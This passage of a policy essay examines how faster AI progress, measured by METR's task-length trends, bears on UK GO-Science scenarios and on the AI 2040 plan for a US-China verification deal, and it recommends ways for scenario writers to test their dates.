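The British government's slower futures, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have a different problem because AI may be progressing faster than they assume. In November, five months after GO-Science published them, METR found that the length of tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, models would go from succeeding half the time on 27-hour tasks now to doing so on tasks of about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

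These measurements make the slower futures less likely than they looked in June, but don't refute them. The trend could break, and both futures leave more than three years for that to happen. METR's tasks are also mostly in software. A department using the scenarios could set signposts now. For example, it could decide to take the slower futures more seriously if the doubling time exceeds a year, and less seriously if models pass 270 hours on schedule.

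GO-Science has no scenario that combines very capable AI with low adoption, and the same evidence makes this gap matter more. Flight argues that AI can improve quickly while companies adopt it slowly, because they have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators and pay for computing power. In Slow Burn, adoption is low only because AI is less capable. An official who drops Slow Burn because of METR's figures will have no low-adoption scenario left, even though those figures don't measure adoption. It would be better to add a scenario in which AI is very capable but adoption is still low.

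*AI 2040* is the one case in which the date seriously damages the plan. Its deal between the United States and China comes in 2029, but the AI Futures Project forecast in November that AI able to replace the best researchers would probably exist in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had already given an even chance that such AI would arrive before 2029, so the deal would have come after it about half the time, unless someone slowed development first.

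The date matters in this scenario because the plan needs monitoring technology that takes one to two years to prepare, followed by a pause before AI takes over the research. If governments had started in December 2026, the technology would have been ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. A deal in 2027 would have to rely on what already exists, such as inspectors, customer records and data on the power use of large buildings. According to Scher and Thiergart, that could work only between very willing governments.

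The forecast excludes a deliberate slowdown, and a deal would be one, so the forecast doesn't refute the plan's main recommendation. But the recommended schedule is a poor guide for a government that believes the forecast. The AI Futures Project could write an emergency version in which the two governments have only months to reach a deal and have no new equipment. It should also keep the original plan, because the forecast has moved by years since January and could move again.

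A writer can test how much a scenario's date matters by moving it a few years in each direction and checking whether the conclusion still follows. It may not if the argument depends on how long something takes to build or on the order of events. Writers should also limit how often they change the published date, because a scenario whose crisis is always three years away can never be proved wrong and can be used to justify funding a research programme indefinitely. A team that studies verification, for example, could publish a commitment to reconsider its topic if, by the end of 2029, the two governments have held no talks on limiting AI and neither has paid for any inspection technology.
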